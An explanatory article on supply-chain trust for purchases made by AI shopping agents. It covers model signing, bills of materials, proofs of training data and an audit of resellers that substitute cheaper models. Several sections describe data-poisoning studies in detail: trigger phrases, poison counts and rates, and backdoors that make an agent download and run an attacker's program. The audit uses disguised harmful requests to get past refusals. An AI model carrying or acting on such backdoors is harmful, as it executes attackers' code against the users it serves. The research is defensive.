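# Supply-chain trust for a single AI action, from model training to payment

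## The companies behind one AI purchase and what each is trusted to do

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call outside programs and act on other systems for a user. In agentic commerce, a user says what they want to buy, and the agent searches, chooses and pays. Each purchase depends on a chain of companies that train the model, own the computers it runs on, relay its messages, write the software around it, sell the goods or move the money. Supply-chain trust is the question of how far the buyer can rely on all of these companies, and on what evidence.

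Shopping through AI agents is still a small business. The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026 (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026), compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. While 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

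### One shirt, seven layers

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy one shirt for at most $30. Seven layers lie between that instruction and the parcel: the model developer, the cloud host, the router or gateway, the orchestration layer, the tool, the shop and the payment service. A layer is a part of the path that someone operates independently of the rest, though one company may run two or three.

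The model developer finishes its main work before the user types anything. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. If another company hosts the model, the developer doesn't see the shirt order. It could still have influenced the choice, by training the model to favour one brand, for instance, and so could anyone who altered the weights in storage. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) notes that different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model sits in storage between those stages. If permissions or signing are weak, an insider could change the model there and affect many applications at once. The user trusts the developer to have built a model that treats $30 as a spending limit and to have protected it from tampering.

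The order begins in the orchestration layer, the software that runs the agent's loop, passes messages to the model and carries out the tool calls it returns. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call much the same component the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The layer's operator can see more of the order than anyone else: the user's exact words, the search results and often the logins. A faulty or hostile orchestration layer could drop the $30 limit before the model reads it, or place an order the model never proposed. The user trusts the operator to pass the instruction on intact and to carry out only the calls the model makes. The company behind the model is badly placed to check this. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats as typical an arrangement in which the vendor hosts and logs the model, while the loop and the tools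 run on the operator's machines, where the vendor can't see them.

The operator may also take money from sellers. In *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, LaMontagne quotes Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, who warns that AI platforms can take advertising money without telling consumers what drives a recommendation. The agent might then stay within the $30 limit but pick the shirt whose seller paid the most for advertising.

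A relay often sits between the orchestration layer and the model. It may be a gateway, which is software an organisation runs itself to reach many model providers through one interface, and which holds the keys to their services. Or it may be a router, which is a third party's service that forwards requests to model providers. Requests and replies pass through either one as readable text, so it could send the request to a cheaper model than the one the user chose, or change the shop's address in the model's reply. The user trusts it to forward everything unaltered and to protect any keys it holds.

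The cloud host runs the model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides this infrastructure into hosts, integrators who set up the systems, and developers who make the hardware, operating systems and networking, so "the host" is shorthand for several suppliers. Unless the hardware shields the memory, the host can read the order. It could also run an altered copy of the model or a different model. The user needs the host to run the named model on the text it received.

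The model now returns a tool call, such as a search for shirts under $30. A tool is an outside program or service, and many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard created by Anthropic. The tool's operator sees the query and anything else the agent sends, which may include a size and a delivery address. The operator could leave out cheaper shirts, misstate a price or add text to the results that the model mistakes for an instruction. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) finds that on current platforms the agent in charge accepts content from outside services without a cryptographic check of its integrity. The user therefore has to trust the tool to do what its description says and nothing else.

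The shop sees the order, the account and the address, but normally not the user's instruction to the AI. Luitel (2026) explains in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that an application can present an access token, a piece of data that opens the user's account, weeks after the user approved it. The token looks equally valid to the shop whether today's spending limit is $30 or $300. The user also trusts the shop not to raise the price or send a different shirt.

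The shop must also decide whether to trust the claim that this agent represents this customer. This makes the shop a relying party, meaning a party that must decide whether to act on someone else's claim. The largest American retailers have made different decisions. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents such as Meta's Muse, while Walmart admits approved ones under limits that the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

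The payment service comes last. It sees an amount, a payee and an account, and usually knows little about the shirt. It could charge the wrong sum or pay the wrong party. Many schemes now give the agent a tokenised credential, a stand-in for one payment method, so that the agent never receives the live card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The user trusts the service to charge only what those permissions allow and to correct errors. The second expectation is uncertain. Hedges describes the rules on fraud and chargebacks as still under negotiation where agents are involved, and *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that large US banks are telling customers they may have to bear the cost of an agent's errors.

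No company involved in an AI purchase sees the whole process. Luitel writes about an order that the user had expressly forbidden, "Each company can verify only the part it sees." *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that a business that wants to trust an agent's output must verify the model, the tools and any other agents that took part, because each influences the result. A person buying a shirt can't make all of those checks.

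### The odds across seven layers

A short calculation gives a sense of scale. Let each of the seven layers behave correctly in 99% of orders, and let their failures be independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all seven behave correctly is then

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932,

or about 93%. Roughly one order in fifteen meets a fault somewhere. At 99.9% per layer the figure rises to 99.3%. If six layers stay at 99% and one drops to 90%, it falls to about 85%, so a single weak supplier costs more than the length of the chain.

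The 99% is a round number that nobody has measured, and it looks too high for the agent's judgement. In autumn 2026 Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask.

The assumption that failures are independent is more doubtful. If a gateway holds the keys to the model host, the tool and the payment account, a thief who breaks into it can use all three in the user's name, so the three failures happen together. Even a payment service that has an excellent record and follows its own rules exactly will accept a valid key from the thief.

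Shared keys need not lower the 93%. If each layer is right 99% of the time, the chance that all seven are right lies between 93%, when no two failures ever coincide, and 99%, when they always do. But shared keys can make one layer less useful as a check on another. Suppose the payment service is meant to catch any price that the gateway has altered. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of orders, or one in 10,000. If the same stolen keys defeat both, the figure can be as high as one in 100, which is no better than having no check.

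*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, examines pairs of layers to see whether a break-in at one could cause harm at the other while bypassing the second layer's defences. It identifies 12 such routes but marks three as more speculative because few works show them directly. Shared suppliers also link otherwise unrelated customers. *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (2026) considers the sampling code, which picks each next word from the probabilities that a model produces. Thousands of financial institutions rely on cloud and model services that contain such code, so one compromise there could affect all their outputs at once.

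### What trust can rest on

Trust here means relying on something without checking it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes it as reliance on an agent's output under uncertainty, and treats it as a judgement that depends on context rather than a fixed property of the system. For example, a user may sensibly trust a shop with $30 but not with a medical history.

Users do not need to trust a company about what they know directly. A user who opens the parcel and finds a blue shirt in the right size knows what the shop sent. Users mostly cannot get this kind of knowledge about the other six layers, and it tends to come after they have paid.

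Assurance from a third party is easier to get, but it shifts the trust to that third party. When a browser or an agent connects to the shop, a certificate authority vouches that the site controls its domain name. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that these certificates authenticate domains, not conduct, so a dishonest shop can hold a valid one. Rating sites do address conduct, but the user has to trust whoever runs the ratings.

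Past behaviour is another kind of evidence. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) models trust as a prediction in which Alice uses her earlier dealings with Bob to estimate how likely he is to serve her well next time. It also requires that Alice be able to revise the estimate, because Bob may change. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that someone sets for a given task. It notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. A tool's record of 500 faultless searches is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a payment.

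*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a finer division by Hu and Rong, who sort trust between agents into six categories: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Constraint is the most useful to a shopper. A payment credential capped at $30 limits the loss regardless of the agent's character or history, though it doesn't ensure that the shirt is good.

### Five tools of evidence

Most of what the parties to an order learn about each other is somebody's word. Five technical tools make that word easier to check.

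A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation derives from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the user approved a cart with a $29 shirt and the same shirt is $39 at checkout, the two carts' hashes differ. A hash alone does not identify who made it, and someone who swaps the file can swap the hash too.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved that exact message. If the shop signs its offer of one blue shirt at $29, the payment service can detect any later change to the price.

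A provenance record is a statement, usually signed, of where something came from and how it was made. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI wants the record to list each source with its exact version, origin and hash, and to describe how the raw data was processed. In the shirt order, such a record could link the model that picked the shirt to its developer and training data.

An attestation is a signed claim about a specific fact, which another party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, sets out three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. Before the shirt order reaches the model, the cloud host could attest to the code its server is running, using evidence supplied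 by the processor. "Attestation" is also used more loosely for a formal statement that a product meets certain requirements, so a buyer who hears that a supplier "has an attestation" should ask which is meant.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signed records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), another IETF standard, compares registering a record in such a log to visiting a notary. The log service checks the record's signature and whether the record meets the service's admission policy, then adds it to the list and returns a receipt proving that it is there. Everyone with access must see the same records in the same order. If the shop logs its $29 offer, it can add a $39 offer later, but it cannot remove the first offer or show the bank and the user different histories.

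### Four questions about a signed claim

If the signature on the shop's offer is valid, the payment service can tell who made the offer and that no one has altered it, but not whether what it says is complete or true.

A signature identifies a key, but a certificate or some other outside assurance is needed to link that key to a company. If a thief copies a shop's key, the thief's offers also pass verification. Signing protects an offer only against later changes, so an offer that already contains an error still gets a valid signature.

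Completeness is harder to verify. A tool could sign a list of three shirts, all real and correctly priced, but leave out a fourth at $18, and every signature would still be valid. A transparency log helps somewhat because it preserves whatever has been entered in it. But Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register only some of their statements, or none, and they advise relying parties to reject any signed statement that has no receipt from a log they trust. This rule makes issuers log the records they want others to accept, but it can't reveal records they withhold.

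Under the same standard, "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer", not that it is true. The shop could sign a description that reads "100% cotton" and send polyester. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) finds this gap in two of the main schemes for agent purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol of OpenAI and Stripe. Both strengthen the evidence of what was executed and who authorised it, but neither specifies whether the delivered product matches the listing.

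A signed statement from the shop is still useful if it is false, because the shop cannot easily deny making it and the user can use it as evidence in a dispute. But someone must first discover that it is false. A textile laboratory could test the shirt and sign its own statement, and the user would then be relying on the laboratory.

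## A signed record of a training run, and what it leaves out

The model that chooses the shirt is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers which documents it was trained on. A buyer who wants to know usually gets a model card, a description that the developer writes and publishes with the model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing guarantees that such a card is complete or accurate.

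Researchers at Ghent University and the research institute imec propose an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the datasets, software and settings behind a model. It is similar to the parts lists that some software makers keep for their programs. A dishonest developer could falsify an inventory as easily as a model card, so the researchers built a prototype platform that itself trains the model, compiles the inventory during training and signs the result.

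### Training on a locked platform

An engineer sends the platform a dataset, a model to train and settings such as the number of passes through the data (epochs). A worker machine downloads these files and trains the model inside a container, a software environment sealed off from the rest of the machine. After training, the worker computes a hash of every input and output file: the dataset, the original model, the trained model, the logs and the performance figures. It puts the hashes in a file that follows in-toto, a framework for recording each step in making a piece of software, and signs the file. Then it generates and signs the bill of materials, which adds the settings and details of the container.

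Anyone who receives the trained model can ask the platform to check the signatures and compare the model's hash with the one on file.

The platform signs everything with a single private key that it holds itself, so trusting a bill means trusting whoever runs the platform. A dishonest operator, or someone who stole the key, could sign a bill for a training run that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a tamper-resistant device and later giving each approved organisation its own key. Separate keys would limit the damage from one theft, but they would also return some of the signing to the organisations whose claims the platform is supposed to check.

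Users can't run their own training code, because a hostile script on the worker could bypass the recording or falsify the bill, for example by training on a second dataset that the bill doesn't list. The platform offers only approved workflows, which use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, to sort items into categories or predict a number from tables or images. None of them trains a language model, so nobody could have made the shopper's model there. Other projects, such as Atlas, run the training inside processors that shield it and attest to it. Vandendriessche and colleagues think this gives strong guarantees but ties users to particular hardware. They would like to add support for such processors later so that users could bring more of their own code.

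The record takes little time to make. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, five epochs of training took 13.1 seconds on average, and making the record took another 0.39 seconds. A hundred epochs took 230.8 seconds, and the record 0.38. The overhead fell from 3% to under 0.2% because the extra epochs reused the same files and added nothing to hash. A dataset of many terabytes would take far longer to hash, but also far longer to train on.

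The evidence on security is more limited. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects changes to any recorded file. For most other attacks, they describe the threat and the measure that should stop it but do not test the attack. For instance, a safe loader should block code hidden in a submitted model, or the container should confine it, but an attacker who escaped from the container could corrupt the whole process. They also concede that "malicious but valid datasets" will pass, because the platform checks the data's structure but not its quality or purpose.

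### Signing the finished model

A developer who uses no such platform can still sign the finished model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool hashes each file in the model's folder and records its location and hash in a list called a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, and a recipient repeats the hashing and compares the results with the manifest.

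The developer can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, which is a signing service also used for software releases. With Sigstore, the recipient states whose signature they expect and which login service vouches for that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. Some large suppliers have adopted the method. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle supports the same format.

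Such a signature would expose an insider's changes to a stored model, a threat that worries the Coalition for Secure AI. Red Hat also lists dataset poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in training data, among the attacks that signing helps to prevent. But a signature protects a dataset, like the shop's offer, only against changes made after signing. If the dataset was already poisoned, the owner signs the harmful material along with the rest.

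### A gate for incoming models

Signatures protect only the people who check them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that every outside model must pass before a company fine-tunes or uses it.

The supplier would provide signed claims about the model's training and release. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. The release claims cover the model's identity and file format, any executable code inside it, the results of security scans and the permissions it needs. Each claim includes the hash of the files it describes, so a supplier can't reuse claims about a good model for a bad one.

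The gate checks this evidence, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If evidence is missing, the gate quarantines the model rather than blocking it. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that allows code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. The company may also load the model in an isolated environment, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to contact outside servers.

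The gate is still only a design. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much delay it causes, how often it stops harmless models and how much work the quarantine makes for staff. The workload could be heavy, because suppliers rarely tie such claims to their files. Records of origin are hard to manage even for ordinary software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations, where participants complained about the volume of these records, the effort of replacing keys and the difficulty of verifying records across several systems.

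Tan and colleagues accept that scanning files can't reliably find a subtle backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A supplier acting in good faith could make full and truthful claims about a model, and the model could still pass the gate with a backdoor.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoned training data generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

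The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained a model on every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

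Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. To detect this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, a share that shrinks as the model grows:

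| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no less vulnerable to the poisoning. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned the later fine-tuning stage. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

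Gibberish does little harm, however, because a shopper would notice it and at worst lose an order. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### What a perfect record would have shown

Suppose a platform like AIBoMGen had supervised the 13-billion-parameter run and made no mistakes. The bill of materials would list the settings, the container, and the hashes of the dataset and the finished model. The 250 documents were already in the dataset when training began, so the dataset's hash would cover them. Every signature would verify and every entry would be true, but the bill would not show that some of the training data was harmful.

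An auditor with a copy of the dataset would be unlikely to find the poison by reading samples. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 would be poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would have to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance. Software can scan the whole dataset, but only for patterns that somebody has thought to look for.

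The record becomes more useful once someone has found the poison. If a developer has kept bills for all its models, it can look up which ones trained on the poisoned version of the dataset and withdraw or retest those models. Without the bills, it would have to rely on memory and internal notes.

### Poison that reaches an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then post-trained each one on clean data to be an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

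The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, so the victim's own request could activate the backdoor. A rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, worked on 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size) and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a buyer who tested such an agent on normal tasks would have found nothing wrong.

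These results don't mean that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, with the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The 0.1% poisoning rate is 200 times higher, which implies about 500,000 documents. But the attack was stronger on larger agents, with the file-path trigger working on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest and 92.7% for the largest. Nobody has published the same experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

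The most effective poison was also the hardest to filter out, because it stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose, as technical documentation might. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The shopper's $30 cap on the payment credential is one such check.

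Souly and colleagues mixed the poison into the data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get it there through the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that someone posts in a website's comments. They used simulations on stored copies of web pages, so as not to post anything harmful. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product,

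0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Some poison is fragile, though. When a model paraphrased the text before training, the gibberish type disappeared, while about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Graf and colleagues also tested a poison relevant to shopping, using text that favours one of two rival companies, such as Citroën and Renault. The raw models, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters, clearly shifted towards the favoured company. Instruction tuning with clean data removed much of the shift, and more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. This conflicts with the trend that Hu and colleagues found, but the two groups used different poisons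 and measured different things. It is still unknown whether a planted preference for one shirt brand would survive in a large commercial model.

### Proving the data to a sceptic

All these attacks involve an honest developer using bad data. A dishonest developer could also train on undeclared data. AIBoMGen guards against this by taking control of the training away from the developer, which is hard to imagine for companies that train on their own large clusters.

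Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a method that doesn't require moving the training. They introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. In their version, the trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original.

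Their cheaper test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on *d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. This value tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on *d*. If the trainer invented a checkpoint or skipped many of the declared documents, the jumps are missing or too small. The verifier tests a sample of documents and repeats only the suspicious stretches of training. The trainer must also derive the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset, which makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that leads to the same model.

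With a 1% sample, the new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the training itself. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, they exposed invented checkpoints, spliced training runs and missing data. They were weak against small additions of undeclared data, because a verifier can't test whether the model memorized a document it doesn't know about. Repeating the right stretch of training would reveal the addition, but the verifier has to know which stretch to repeat. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

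Cryptographers have since tried zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, so that neither can be changed later, and then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then query the hidden data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, judge such proofs usually too slow to be practical. Their example takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) saves time by proving properties of the finished model without re-running the training. That kind of proof can support a claim about what the model does, but it doesn't list the data the model was trained on.

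Liu and Sharma's own method comes closer to a full record. Training consists of many small updates, each based on one batch of data. At every update, a recording program stores a hash of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It links each entry to the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. It also replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether the declared batch produces the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19%. In tests where undeclared text was spread evenly through the run, the method almost always detected amounts large enough to poison a model.

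A rough calculation shows how random replay can catch so little text. Suppose a dishonest trainer spreads 250 undeclared documents over 250 updates, and a replay always exposes a false entry. The chance that a 1% check catches at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

or 92%, and a 2% check raises it to 99.4%. If the trainer packed the documents into ten updates, the 1% check would catch them only about 10% of the time. That might defeat the trainer's own purpose, since Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must meet the poison in a certain number of successive updates before it learns the backdoor.

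The recording program runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it, but a trainer who did could produce a false record. Even a sound record would not have exposed the 250 documents if they had arrived with the rest of a declared web dataset, because the replay would confirm that the model had trained on exactly the data its developer named. If someone later identified a poisoned web page, though, a verifier could use the record to check whether the model had trained on it.

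### The model underneath Composer 2

All these records depend on the developer's willingness to make and publish them. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside developer discovered this within hours by intercepting the tool's traffic on their own computer and reading the model's name in a request.

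Both companies confirmed it. Moonshot wrote in a statement of 20 March that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks AI (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and explains that the company compared candidates on several criteria, including their knowledge of code and how efficiently they would run. Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of code and on simulated programming tasks.

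A customer who relied on the launch announcement therefore didn't know that Moonshot had done the original training and chosen the data for it. This matters for security because a backdoor from the first stage of training can survive later stages that are entirely clean, as Hu and colleagues showed. None of the reports alleges that Kimi K2.5 contains such a backdoor.

If Cursor had signed the model files, the signature would have been valid but would have identified only Cursor. A bill of materials like AIBoMGen's would have been more informative, because it includes the hash of the model that the developer started from. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so anyone could have compared the hashes. But the bill would have covered only Cursor's part of the training. For the rest, a customer would have needed a second bill from Moonshot and a reliable link between the two, and Vandendriessche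 and colleagues leave such links to future work.

An admission gate would not have helped Cursor's customers either. They use Composer 2 as an online service, so they have no files to hash, and checking which model a remote server runs is a separate problem. Cursor has since become more open about the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the successor, Composer 2.5, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the starting point but lists Cursor's added data as undisclosed.

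## An audit of resellers that claim to serve a named model

Customers who use a model online, as Cursor's do, cannot check the model's files and must trust the operator about which model answered. An operator can run a cheaper model than the one it names and keep the difference in price, and a single reply rarely reveals the switch. Researchers call this model substitution.

The company behind a shopping agent might buy access to OpenAI's GPT-5 from a reseller. If the reseller sends the shirt request to a small free model instead, that model picks the shirt while the company pays for GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of such swaps among unofficial resellers.

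### Finding the resellers

These resellers offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google in countries where those companies don't sell them, often at a discount. Zhang and colleagues call them shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). They count a service as a shadow API if it bypasses the developer's regional limits, sells access under its own credentials and doesn't disclose where it sends requests. This definition excludes routers such as OpenRouter, which disclose their suppliers.

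The researchers began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had code that called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched public code on GitHub for other projects that used the shadow APIs' web addresses, and repeated the search until no new resellers appeared. They found 17 resellers, whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who disclose no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17, and four of the services have since closed. The list covers resellers that academics use, and the wider market may differ.

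The researchers fully audited three resellers, labelled A, E and H, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and sold a wide range of models. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each reseller, making 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one reseller). They also put the same questions to the developers' own services. They didn't warn the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change their behaviour.

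### Accuracy and safety

The researchers tested accuracy with competition mathematics (AIME 2025), advanced science questions (GPQA), medical exam questions and a legal reasoning task. The largest gap was in medicine, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of the questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through reseller A than through the official service. Some endpoints did well, and reseller E averaged only 2.6 points below the official services in mathematics and science.

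To test safety, the researchers disguised harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 from OpenAI and 0.04 through reseller A. A safety researcher who relied on a reseller could therefore have judged the real model to be safer or more dangerous than it is.

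Gaps like these show that customers did not get what the official service provides, but they do not identify the model that answered.

### Fingerprinting by chosen questions

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to identify the model behind an endpoint. The program sends questions chosen to draw different answers from different models, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and measures how far that list is from the lists for 60 known models. An endpoint fails if the closest match is not the model the reseller claims to sell.

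Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed: five at reseller A, two at E and four at H. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official service. Six of the failures show how little the price had to do with the apparent model:

| Sold as | Reseller | Closest match | Price relative to official |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 0.71 |
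| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | about 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 7.2 |

GLM-4-9B is an openly available model with 9 billion parameters, so reseller A appears to have charged the full price of GPT-5 for something that costs very little to run. But GLM-4-9B was only the nearest match, not a close one. The two supposed GPT-5 endpoints lay 20.9 and 23.5 units from their reference, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 lay 13.1 from its reference. The endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 in mathematics, which is surprisingly good for such a small model. Zhang and colleagues reply that a substitute can score almost as well as the original on standard tests. They found that Qwen2.5-7B nearly equals GPT-4o-mini in science, at 42.9% against 44.6%. But it did much worse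 in mathematics, at 3.3% against 14.4%, and GPT-5 is a far stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. The resellers could have sent some requests to the real GPT-5, or used a stronger model that was not among the 60. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it.

Four of the 11 failures pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a swap would not normally save a reseller money, so careless routing or a fingerprinting error seems at least as likely as fraud. Even so, Reseller A charged $0.71 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, well above Google's price for either that model ($0.10) or Gemini 2.5 Flash ($0.30), which the answers resembled.

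To estimate how often the fingerprint is wrong, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap wrongly failed the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the swaps 5% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce 0.7 failures on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But the trial covered only three honest models, and the error rate for other models could be higher.

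Zhang and colleagues found no link between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy. They conclude that price isn't even a weak guide to quality, but 24 endpoints are too few to establish that.

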